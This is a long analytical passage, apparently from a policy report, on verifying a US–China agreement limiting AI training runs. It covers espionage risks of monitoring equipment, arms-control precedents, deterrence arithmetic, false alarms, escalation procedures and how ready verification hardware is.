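Counterintelligence, the work of protecting a country's secrets from foreign spies, would give an agency two reasons to refuse. A rival's device inside a data centre might steal secrets. Even if the device worked exactly as promised, the rival would learn more about the country's computing power.

### What a rival could learn

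*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers would also show how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a leading AI company organises its most valuable process. This is collateral information, meaning secrets that a monitor learns through inspection but does not need in order to judge compliance.

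If a state declared a data centre with the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips, a rival could calculate that the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A rival with good satellites could already roughly estimate this. But satellites cannot show how often the chips fail, or how quickly engineers can switch them from answering customers to training.

The risk is greater where intelligence analysts or the armed forces share chips with commercial customers. If 1 per cent of a data centre's answers came from intelligence work, a daily audit of 3,000 random answers would send about 30 intelligence answers to a room containing a rival's computer.

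### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. A state could remove the obstacle people usually cite, the fear of secret cheating, by letting inspectors go anywhere, but states hold back because the access that proves their compliance also exposes their weaknesses.

In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, an agreement that involves inspection requires a risk of detection high enough to make cheating not worthwhile. It also requires that the inspecting state not learn so much that it would gain more from attacking or starting an arms race than from keeping the agreement.

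A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these conditions can clash. Suppose that a secret project costs 1 unit and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 60, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. Discovery would end the agreement and cost the cheat 10. The model assumes that everyone learns of a finished weapon at once, and that monitors detect an unfinished project with probability τ. Cheating therefore does not pay if

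10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 5,

which means that τ must be at least 44 per cent. If the rival's satellites can manage only 20 per cent, the state has to admit inspectors or equipment. Suppose, however, that any access that raised τ above 35 per cent would also show the rival how to cripple the state's defences. No agreement would then be possible. If the danger began only at 60 per cent, the two sides could settle on any level between 44 and 60.

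The model also implies that some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying. Hashes and sealed audits are meant to come close to that condition.

The theory has some historical support. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a broad limit on arms would have required, because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which each navy could count through ordinary espionage.

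### Missiles, biotechnology and AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. They look at how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspecting a widely used technology is likely to expose unrelated secrets.

Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to tell apart from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both programmes. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets took off from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Missiles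 also had few uses, so the inspections in later treaties revealed relatively little about other forces.

Biotechnology is harder on both counts. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes. States have banned biological weapons but never agreed on a system for verifying the ban. Daley notes that disputes over trade secrets, biodefence and export controls also contributed to that failure.

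Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of wide use and indistinguishable purposes a "dead zone" for arms control. Of the five technologies they place there, which include drones and cyber weapons, only biological weapons have an agreement. They expect AI to fall in the same group and predict that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges.

That prediction is too strong for a limit on the size of training runs and fits a ban on particular uses much better. Vaynman and Volpe are mainly concerned with limits on military AI, which would require inspectors to work out what a system is for. A size limit could apply to all runs, so the Verifier would not have to tell military from civilian ones.

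AI's wide use would still be a problem under either rule, although the wide civilian use of chemicals did not prevent the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but the treaty still allows intrusive ones. However, chemical weapons had a narrow military role, while Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to spread through the armed forces as well as the civilian economy.

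In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that adversaries who expect deception sometimes agree to intensive verification as a calculated risk when a change of leaders or social unrest makes the future uncertain.

### Why each side would suspect the other's equipment

States have often used inspections to spy. According to Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly accepted. Vaynman and Volpe found that in 1967 West German officials feared the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could "create an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

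The closest precedent for a hostile tap comes from Iraq in the 1990s, where United Nations inspectors were looking for weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The *Washington Post* reported in 1999 that US intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' remote monitoring system without the UN's knowledge.

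Intelligence services have also tampered with equipment that governments bought for themselves. In 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines, and had weakened the machines so that they could read customers' messages. More than 100 countries bought the machines, but the Soviet Union and China never did.

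American officials have similar fears about Chinese equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE was a direct threat to American networks. Many small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalled this in a November report on Chinese AI models, adding that removing such technology takes years and costs taxpayers billions of dollars. A warning is weaker evidence than the Iraqi and Swiss cases, in which journalists and scholars describe actual spying. But an agency that had supported removing Huawei's equipment would find it awkward to approve a Chinese tap.

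China has raised its own doubts about American chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely, and demanded an explanation of their "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. The regulator's statement cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had the technology (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

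These accusations do not prove that the chips had hidden functions. The regulator may also have had commercial or diplomatic motives, since Washington had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier. But if ordinary commercial chips attract this much suspicion, a device built to report to the American government would attract more.

### How the design answers these fears

Cankaya accepts that monitoring equipment must not make a data centre less secure. In his design, the audit happens on site, only hashes and agreed verdicts leave, and the Prover sees every outgoing bit. A malicious tap could still copy customer data or model weights passing through its cable, but it would have trouble sending them out of the data centre.

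The Prover's copy and the re-sending of the signal strongly protect the fibre that carries the hashes, but stolen data could still leave through a side channel, or with an inspector or guard whom the Verifier had recruited. The reported spying in Iraq used hidden equipment and people, so an agency would probably worry most about these.

The inspected state could reduce the danger by supplying some of the equipment itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. The observed country could inspect the plane before the flight or provide its own. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly built infrastructure, but they still consider verification research one of the more suitable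 areas for rivals to cooperate on.

It is also easier to prove what a simple device collects. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls this demonstrable control. Before accepting a monitoring tool, a state wants proof that the tool gathers only the agreed information, but its rival may not want to reveal how the tool works. A tap that cuts up a stream of data and hashes the pieces has no secret method to protect. Software that judges the content of audited conversations is a harder case, because a Verifier would like to keep some of its tests secret.

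Hashes do not prevent sabotage. All traffic at the edge of the data centre has to pass through an active tap, so a hidden function in the tap could cut the connection during a crisis. The Verifier could trigger this function with a signal in an ordinary-looking customer request, because the tap reads incoming traffic. The Prover could keep a spare cable ready and bypass the tap by hand, but this would leave a gap in the record, and the two governments would need to agree in advance on when it was allowed.

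### What the hashes still give away

Hashes hide the content of the data, but their number and timing can reveal how busy the chips are. The 256-chip unit in Cankaya's traffic estimate sends 384,800 tokens per second. With one token per packet and one hash per 100 packets, the tap produces 3,848 hashes per second. If the rate falls to 1,000 every night, the Verifier learns that demand drops by about three-quarters. If it falls to zero for a week, the unit has either broken down or moved to work that produces no answers for customers, such as training.

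Daley warns that a rival could combine many such clues. A series of totals might reveal the timing of a company's experiments, and a record of breakdowns would show how reliable the country's computing is. The rival could add information from power use, satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific publications. It could also store everything and analyse it later with better AI, so the Prover has to consider what future systems might infer, as well as present ones.

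Better AI could even help a rival guess the content of short messages. In the earlier calculation, a month of guessing with a mining chip covered about seven tokens if 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point. A model that narrowed this to ten would extend the reach to

log₁₀(5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 21 tokens.

The recommended minimum of ten tokens per message would then be too short. One hash for every 100 packets would still be safe against this kind of guessing, because 100 tokens with ten possibilities each make 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Daley's warning about future analysis is therefore more serious for timing and totals than for the content of well-designed hashes.

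The Prover could hide its quiet periods by sending dummy data to keep the number of hashes per second constant. This would be practical at the edge, where a whole unit sends less than a gigabit per second, but some random checks would then land on dummy data. If half the hashes covered dummy data, the Verifier would need about 600 checks to examine 300 real answers. Marking the dummy hashes in the public manifest would reveal the quiet periods.

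Daley proposes a general requirement, which he calls filterability, that the evidence of compliance be separable from everything else and that the inspected state be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of frontier chips can do the same against a state. That caution applies to Cankaya's system, which nobody has yet built or attacked as a whole.

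Daley also wants to limit how long the parties keep records, which conflicts with Cankaya's plan to recheck old records with better software. The conflict is only partial, because the Prover keeps the readable data and the Verifier could delete the arrival times while keeping the hashes. But the Prover could not confirm that a foreign agency had deleted every copy.

Some disclosures cannot be filtered out because they are the evidence of compliance. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* gives the example of a treaty that requires states to reveal where their military bases are. An enemy could use the same information to choose targets. A register of data centres would create the same risk, and a limit on training requires the Verifier to learn roughly how large the largest runs are.

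According to Daley, these fears can reinforce themselves. A state that fears spying provides less data, which makes the other side less certain that it is complying. Critics of the agreement then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He compares this to the nuclear test ban talks in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

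### Are the companies' secrets already exposed?

The AI Frontiers commentary, which proposes sending inspectors into AI companies, argues that inspection would change little because states can already steal the companies' secrets. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems. A foreign government could bribe or threaten staff, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. The commentary predicts that any country racing ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

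The former officials' warnings at the July 2026 hearing reported by Defense One give this view some support. A month earlier, witnesses at a House committee hearing on Chinese economic espionage against AI said that decades of technology theft had strengthened China (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

An agency could accept all of this and still refuse the equipment. Stolen information may be old, incomplete or planted, and the thief risks discovery. An inspector with a legal right to read a company's files gets current information and can ask questions about it. The agency could also argue that companies should fix weak security, and that a company that did so would still have to admit the inspectors. The two countries might also lose unequally, since whichever was ahead would have more to give away.

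The argument that spies can already steal a company's secrets works better for taps than for the inspectors it was meant to defend. Taps and sealed audits should reveal much less than full access to a company's files, so they would add little to what a capable spy service could already steal. But intelligence or military work on the same chips may be much better protected than the company's files, so an agency can't judge the risk to that work by how easily spies can steal from the company.

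### Could classified sites be exempt?

The simplest way to protect secret work would be to leave it out of the agreement. Cankaya mentions this only in passing, saying that thorough verification may be especially necessary if military AI has no exemption.

Even a small exemption could allow a large violation. Suppose a state has computing power equal to two million H100 chips and exempts 5 per cent of it. The exempt sites would have the equivalent of 100,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If both states did this, the agreement would restrict their companies while each government kept a secret frontier project.

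A cap on exempt chips would limit the damage. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take nine and a half months. The cap would have to cover the whole country, because ten sites with 10,000 chips each could share a training run. Inspectors could count the chips before delivery to a classified building, and tracking from the factory would help confirm the total, so nobody from the rival state would have to go inside. But a cap would not stop a government from running a forbidden model it had trained before the agreement. Armed forces that rely heavily on AI might also find 10,000 chips far too few.

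An exemption would be easier to define if secret work had its own buildings. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that inspection is less dangerous where few other secrets are kept in the same place, so moving intelligence and military work off commercial clusters would make those clusters safer to monitor. The move would cost money and leave some chips idle when they could be serving customers. The rival would also learn which buildings to spy on or attack, unless the state could hide them among other government sites.

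Past treaties offer compromises between full access and none. Vaynman and Volpe describe how a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspections could happen. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly count the chips at a classified site and check how they were connected, without examining what the chips computed. This would suit a limit on computing power but would do little to enforce a rule about what people may use a model for.

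The two sides would also need to agree on the exemptions before inspections began. If a state declared a busy data centre classified after the Verifier had asked to check it, the Verifier would have trouble telling a real military secret from a violation. The US had similar trouble with Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself from American attempts to overthrow him, but senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

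## Why might an agency disbelieve a clean result from the other side?

Suppose taps and audits have run in a rival's data centres for six months without finding a violation. The Verifier's intelligence agency then has to tell its government how strongly this result suggests compliance, since the rival may have kept the agreement or broken it undetected.

### How much a clean result is worth

How much a clean result should reassure an agency depends on how likely the system was to catch cheating. Suppose the agency began with a 20 per cent suspicion that its rival was cheating. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would cheat and 80 would be honest. If the system catches 80 per cent of cheats, four of the 20 escape, and a clean result lowers the suspicion to 4 in 84, or about 5 per cent. If it catches only 30 per cent, 14 escape, and a clean result lowers the suspicion only to 14 in 94, or about 15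 per cent.

The agency may think the lower catch rate is more realistic, even if the equipment did well in tests. The Prover controls the building, can study copies of the equipment in private, and can wait until it is confident that an attack will work. The equipment might stop 80 per cent of the attacks that engineers try, but a patient state would use only an attack it expected to be among the other 20 per cent.

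Nuclear inspectors have produced misleadingly clean results before. In the decades before 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on facilities that states had declared. According to Baker, it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Inspectors could report accurately on Iraq's declared sites and still miss its weapons programme.

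Governments then strengthened the inspections, and the strongest systems have had no known major failures. But Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious violations, and the record cannot include any that went undiscovered.

### Deterring a cheat who wants to stay hidden

Designers of AI verification reply that they don't have to make cheating impossible. They rely on the covert adversary model from cryptography. Cryptographers had usually designed for either participants who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or participants who will cheat whatever the consequences. Protecting against the second kind takes a lot of computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell argued that many companies and governments fall in between, because they are willing to cheat but only if they can avoid being caught.

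Aumann and Lindell measure protection by a "deterrence factor", the minimum probability of detecting any attempt to cheat. In their basic method, one participant prepares two encrypted copies of a calculation and the other opens one at random to check it. If the first participant has tampered with one copy, the chance of being caught is 50 per cent. With ten copies, nine of them opened, it rises to 90 per cent.

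Cankaya applies the same reasoning to states. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If the gain from cheating is 100 and the penalty is 1,000, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 per cent to deter it. That is a modest requirement, and the risk accumulates if a state keeps cheating. At 10 per cent a month, the chance of getting caught within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent.

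However, a cheat acts on its own estimate of the risk of being caught. A Prover that has practised on a copy of the system and puts that risk at 2 per cent expects to gain 100 and lose 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Aumann and Lindell could prove a minimum chance of detection, whatever the cheat tried. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a whole AI verification system, which also depends on guards, blocking side channels and finding hidden sites.

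### Who would impose the penalty?

A penalty deters only if the cheat expects somebody to impose it. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will deter violators only if they fear consequences that outweigh their gains. In an article the following year, he asked what would happen after detection, and *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his answer.

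Iklé expected that political and economic sanctions would be hard to sustain and would not be enough without a military response. The injured country could restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further and punish the violator. He thought restoration alone was a weak deterrent, because a violator caught cheating would be no worse off than if it had never signed. He summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment would deter better, but the injured country would have to accept higher military spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

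Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to enforce it. This is a strong argument against relying on detection alone, but detection is still useful because a government can hardly respond to a violation it doesn't know about.

Proposals for AI agreements cover punishment in much less detail than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when someone detects a violation, and acknowledge that they do not specify what response would deter one. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including abandoning the limits in return, sanctions, export controls, and cyber or military attacks. They hope the threat would be enough to deter violations, because carrying it out would hurt both sides.

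### When the gain outweighs the penalty

The covert adversary model works badly if a lead in AI could be decisive. A state might believe that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system could disable its rival's weapons or permanently dominate its rival's economy. That country might also be able to ignore any penalty for cheating.

In the table, the penalty stays at 1,000 while the gain rises. In the middle column, the Verifier discovers the violation too late, and the cheat keeps the gain. In the last column, the Verifier discovers it early enough to take the gain away, so cheating does not pay if p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain, where p is the chance of detection.

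| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Detection needed if the cheat loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 500 | 50% | 33% |
| 2,000 | impossible | 67% |
| 10,000 | impossible | 91% |

If cheating would bring only a small gain, it hardly matters whether it is detected early or late. Once the gain exceeds the penalty, late detection cannot deter cheating, and early detection can do so only if it is very reliable.

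The size of the gain is disputed. The AI Futures Project estimates that a small secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, the project would hardly be worth risking a heavy penalty. This estimate would not reassure an agency that expects a sudden breakthrough. Daley adds that if a large enough lead did confer a lasting advantage, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

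The economist Li Gan has put numbers on the problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused frontier development while either could secretly resume. In the main example, whose values are illustrative, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and an unanswered secret advance is worth 3.2 to the cheat. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development too, and both get 1.0. With a chance of detection q, cheating does not pay as long as

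3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5,

so a q of 32 per cent is enough.

The agency may want far more than that. Gan points out that at this level of monitoring, an attempt at a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 5 per cent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, and in the example neither country would pay for even twice as much. An agreement can therefore give a rational rival enough reason to comply, yet leave the agency unlikely to catch one that cheats anyway.

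Gan's result also depends on a believable threat to resume. When Gan replaces the example's risks with the much higher ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, racing becomes so dangerous that the leading country would rather stay paused than resume in response to a violation. For about the first six months, no amount of monitoring would deter the other side. After that, safety research done during the pause would reduce the danger of racing enough for the threat to work. This is a form of Iklé's problem, because the injured country could detect the violation and still decide not to respond.

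### A warning that comes too late

An agency also has to ask whether a warning would leave enough time to act. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". The government would know that its rival had cheated, but it would be too late to stop the rival from having the model.

With 100,000 H100 chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations could finish in 29 days. If monitoring had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm each day, the chance of an alarm before the run ended would be 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77 per cent. But if investigators then needed two weeks to establish that the alarm was genuine, it would have to come in the first 15 days to be confirmed before the run ended, and the chance of that is 54 per cent.

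The time available may also shrink while both sides comply. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up while the leader is paused. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. After two years, the follower would need 5.7 months, even though neither side's AI had improved. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the start, it would need 4.4 months.

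A detection system that was fast enough when the agreement began could therefore become too slow. Gan calculates that the two countries would stop finding the agreement worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. That date depends heavily on the chosen values. For example, halving the cost of monitoring moves it to almost 32 months. The underlying problem depends less on those values, because it arises whenever computing power grows during a pause. A limit on new chips would ease the problem, but the countries would have to agree on that too.

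Daley proposes checking training runs while they are under way, with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties that increase in steps. Recomputing samples of the work months later would still help deter repeated cheating, but it could not stop a single run that had already finished.

### Ten false alarms a day

Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, honest participants receive a message that somebody cheated only if that person did. An AI audit can't guarantee this, because a mismatch between a rerun and the record could come from a lie by the Prover, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory.

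Take an audit of 10,000 answers a day. If honest work fails to match once in 1,000 times, the audit will produce

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. A fault rate of one in 10,000 would bring this down to one a day, and one in a million to about four a year. Nobody knows the real rate, because nobody has run a complete system.

With ten alarms a day, a result with no mismatches would be rare. If there are no mismatches, 10,000 checks can establish that the false share is at most 0.03 per cent, but ten unexplained mismatches would raise that limit to about 0.17 per cent. A result reported to the Verifier as clean may mean that investigators looked into ten mismatches and accepted an innocent explanation for each, so the agency has to trust the investigation as well as the equipment.

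A cheat could also try to hide false answers among the alarms caused by faults. In a fleet that serves 17 billion requests a day, 1.7 million false answers would add an average of only one alarm to the usual ten. Nobody would notice that on a single day, since the daily number would vary by about three anyway. Over 100 days there would be about 1,100 alarms instead of 1,000. That increase is roughly three times the normal variation over 100 days, so a Verifier that knew the normal fault rate would probably notice. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system beforehand, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

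### Investigating in stages

The easiest response to a mismatch is to run the work again. If a cosmic ray disturbed the audit computer, the second run will match the record. But the mismatch will remain if the fault occurred when the Prover's chips first did the work, if the log lists the wrong software version, or if the Prover lied. To tell these cases apart, investigators need more information, such as maintenance records, older versions of the software or access to the original machine.

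Each of these requests exposes more of the Prover's secrets, so it would make no sense to demand all of them after every mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually. The Verifier could first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and then insist on more intrusive checks in one narrow area. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned or impose a partial penalty.

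Cankaya wants the agreed procedure to end reliably in a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves open how it would do so. The two governments would have to settle at least the following points:

- who decides that an explanation is inadequate and moves the investigation to the next stage;
- how long the Prover may take to answer, since every delay uses up warning time;
- how much additional material the Prover must disclose, and to whom;
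- what happens if the evidence never settles the matter.

Deciding how to treat unresolved cases may be the hardest of these problems. Counting them as technical faults gives a cheat an incentive to destroy evidence, but counting them as violations could penalize an honest state for a broken disk.

Even proof of cheating might not show who was responsible. A customer could break the rules on a cloud company's chips, or a company could do so without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose making cloud companies and governments responsible for reporting violations, because they should notice them before a foreign Verifier does. If they failed to report one, that would suggest they were involved. This would be fair for a large training run, but less so for a violation that they could find only by carefully reading customers' conversations.

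### The lesson of Iraq

After failing to uncover Iraq's nuclear programme, foreign governments later made the opposite mistake. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but no stockpiles were found. Cankaya uses this overconfident assessment as a warning against escalating a dispute because of ambiguous technical signs.

An AI agreement could easily produce ambiguous signs of cheating. For example, a data centre might have several unexplained mismatches in one week, its power use might rise, and the Prover might refuse to release its maintenance records. An agency that already suspected cheating might see these events as evidence of it. But a failing cooling system could cause both the mismatches and the extra power use, and the Prover might be withholding the records because they also mention a permitted military project.

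A false accusation would also make later ones harder to believe. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that the administration's failure to win support for these claims led many friendly governments to doubt how well America handled evidence. He adds that some governments may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

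### Three inspections or seven?

Arms control specialists call verification "adequate" if governments can accept the doubt that remains. The dispute over a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s shows that this standard may depend little on technical evidence alone.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests, but seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, but the Soviet government feared they would spy. In 1960, according to a chronology by TIME, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the next year, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies".

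The positions later moved closer. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962 and said he would accept two or three a year. Washington lowered its demand to ten and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963, but the talks stalled at that point.

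Experts could not settle how many inspections were enough, because the answer depended partly on how much Moscow would gain from a secret test and how much it would fear exposure. A seismologist can estimate the number of tremors, but not those two things. Suppose that 50 suspicious tremors occur each year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit. Three inspections then have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If the gain from a secret test is 100 and the penalty for being caught is 1,000, the chance of detection must exceed 10 per cent to deter Moscow, so seven inspections are enough and three are not. If the penalty is 2,000, the threshold falls to 5 per cent and three inspections are enough.

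The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records a disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections were necessary. The Crimson's article argued that advances in seismology made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted, while the government maintained that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons.

In April, newspapers reported a Western compromise proposal. According to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, it was believed to average slightly more than four inspections a year, although the State Department said that nobody had discussed a specific number at the meeting with Khrushchev. On 15 July, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections. They replied that, as a first step, they would accept a ban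 that required no inspections and covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The countries signed such a treaty that year.

An AI agreement could end in a similar compromise. If two governments cannot agree on how to inspect training runs, they might limit only the activities that satellites and chip records can reveal, and leave out training runs, which are the hardest to check.

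### Caution or obstruction?

The test-ban talks also included a long argument about muffled explosions, in which a country weakens the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Daley takes this example from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the local rock, on whether a country could dig the cavity and contain the explosion, and on what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a complete ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what the cheater would risk.

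A similar argument is likely over AI. Somebody will have to decide how large a secret training run the system must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Cankaya himself asks how much hidden computation would matter. Experts can estimate what an evasion would cost, but a critic can always describe another that nobody has tested.

An agency may have good reasons to doubt a clean result. It has to consider what the rival might have learned in private, and being wrong could be disastrous if a single secret model could decide the contest. Its own government may also be tempted to overlook weak evidence after working for years on an agreement. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts how the voluntary pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 held for nearly three years before Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. An adviser who had treated the quiet years as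 proof of Soviet intentions would have been badly wrong.

Doubt can also be a way to block an agreement that someone opposes for other reasons. CNA notes that technical uncertainty and domestic pressure to resume testing both troubled the same talks. Daley warns that some objections will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". An official who wants the country to keep building more powerful AI need not admit it if suggesting that the other side might be cheating is enough to block the agreement.

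Outsiders have difficulty telling the two kinds of doubt apart, especially when the evidence is secret. Daley proposes testing suspected weaknesses against assumptions that both sides have agreed beforehand. Independent teams would repeat the tests, and a trusted panel would publish the conclusions but not the methods of attack. An agency could also be asked to state its standard before the results arrive, such as a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10²⁶ operations within two weeks. Engineers could then try to meet it, and politicians could argue about whether it was too strict. If the agency named no standard, or raised it each time the engineers succeeded, its government would have reason to ask whether any result could satisfy the agency.

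## What could be deployed soon, and what would have to be agreed first?

Engineers can already buy some parts of the verification system. Other parts have worked in tests, and the rest exist only as designs or simulations.

| Readiness | Taps | Recomputation and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Sold today | fibre splitters, programmable chips, optical isolators | servers that can rerun a chatbot's answers, standard hashing software |
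| Tested on a small scale | hashing of large packets at 400 gigabits per second | exact reruns of answers from open models, reruns of training for small models, memory checks |
| Designed or simulated | the gateway device, keyless hashing of small packets at full speed | the sealed audit environment, replay of a frontier training run |

Much of the bottom row is needed because two hostile states would have to share the equipment. The upper rows would be enough for a cloud company that only wanted to show a customer which model it was running.

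Two firms are working on prototypes. Amodo Design's pilot combines taps with the near-match method of Karvonen and colleagues on one rack of chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, which has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team (specialists who try to defeat a system) controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. A sceptical agency would learn more from those results than from a demonstration by the equipment's makers, although a real Prover, unlike the red team, would control the building.

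IFP wants the US government to pay for much more of this work. It proposes a consortium led by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models. The consortium would set up shared testbeds, run prize competitions with philanthropic money and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, though that would cover all of CAISI's work.

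### How long might it take?

Published estimates range from weeks to several years, partly because they measure different things. Cankaya's estimate of "weeks or months" is for installing equipment that already exists. He and his colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Plan A allows one or two years to prepare its monitoring technology. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that states would need a few years of serious effort.

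All these figures come from people who design or recommend verification systems, none from a government. Leicht and Singer (2026) are more cautious in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

Limited manufacturing capacity could also delay a working design. At the 2023 rate of production, manufacturers would need almost six years to make enough optical switches to sample the traffic between 15 million chips, even if they sold none to anyone else. Edge taps do not need these switches, which is another reason to deploy edge taps first.

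### Disconnecting the fast cables

Governments could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that with a year's notice they could do this securely, either by unplugging the fast cables between racks or by fitting simple devices that cap the data rate.

This would hamper training far more than inference. The fast cables carry about 400 gigabytes per second, so they can move a terabyte of gradients, one full set for a model with a trillion weights, in

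10¹² ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 2.5 seconds.

At an ordinary internet speed of 100 megabytes per second, the transfer would take almost three hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, the strictest limit in the essay, it would take about 116 days. A training run needs thousands of such transfers.

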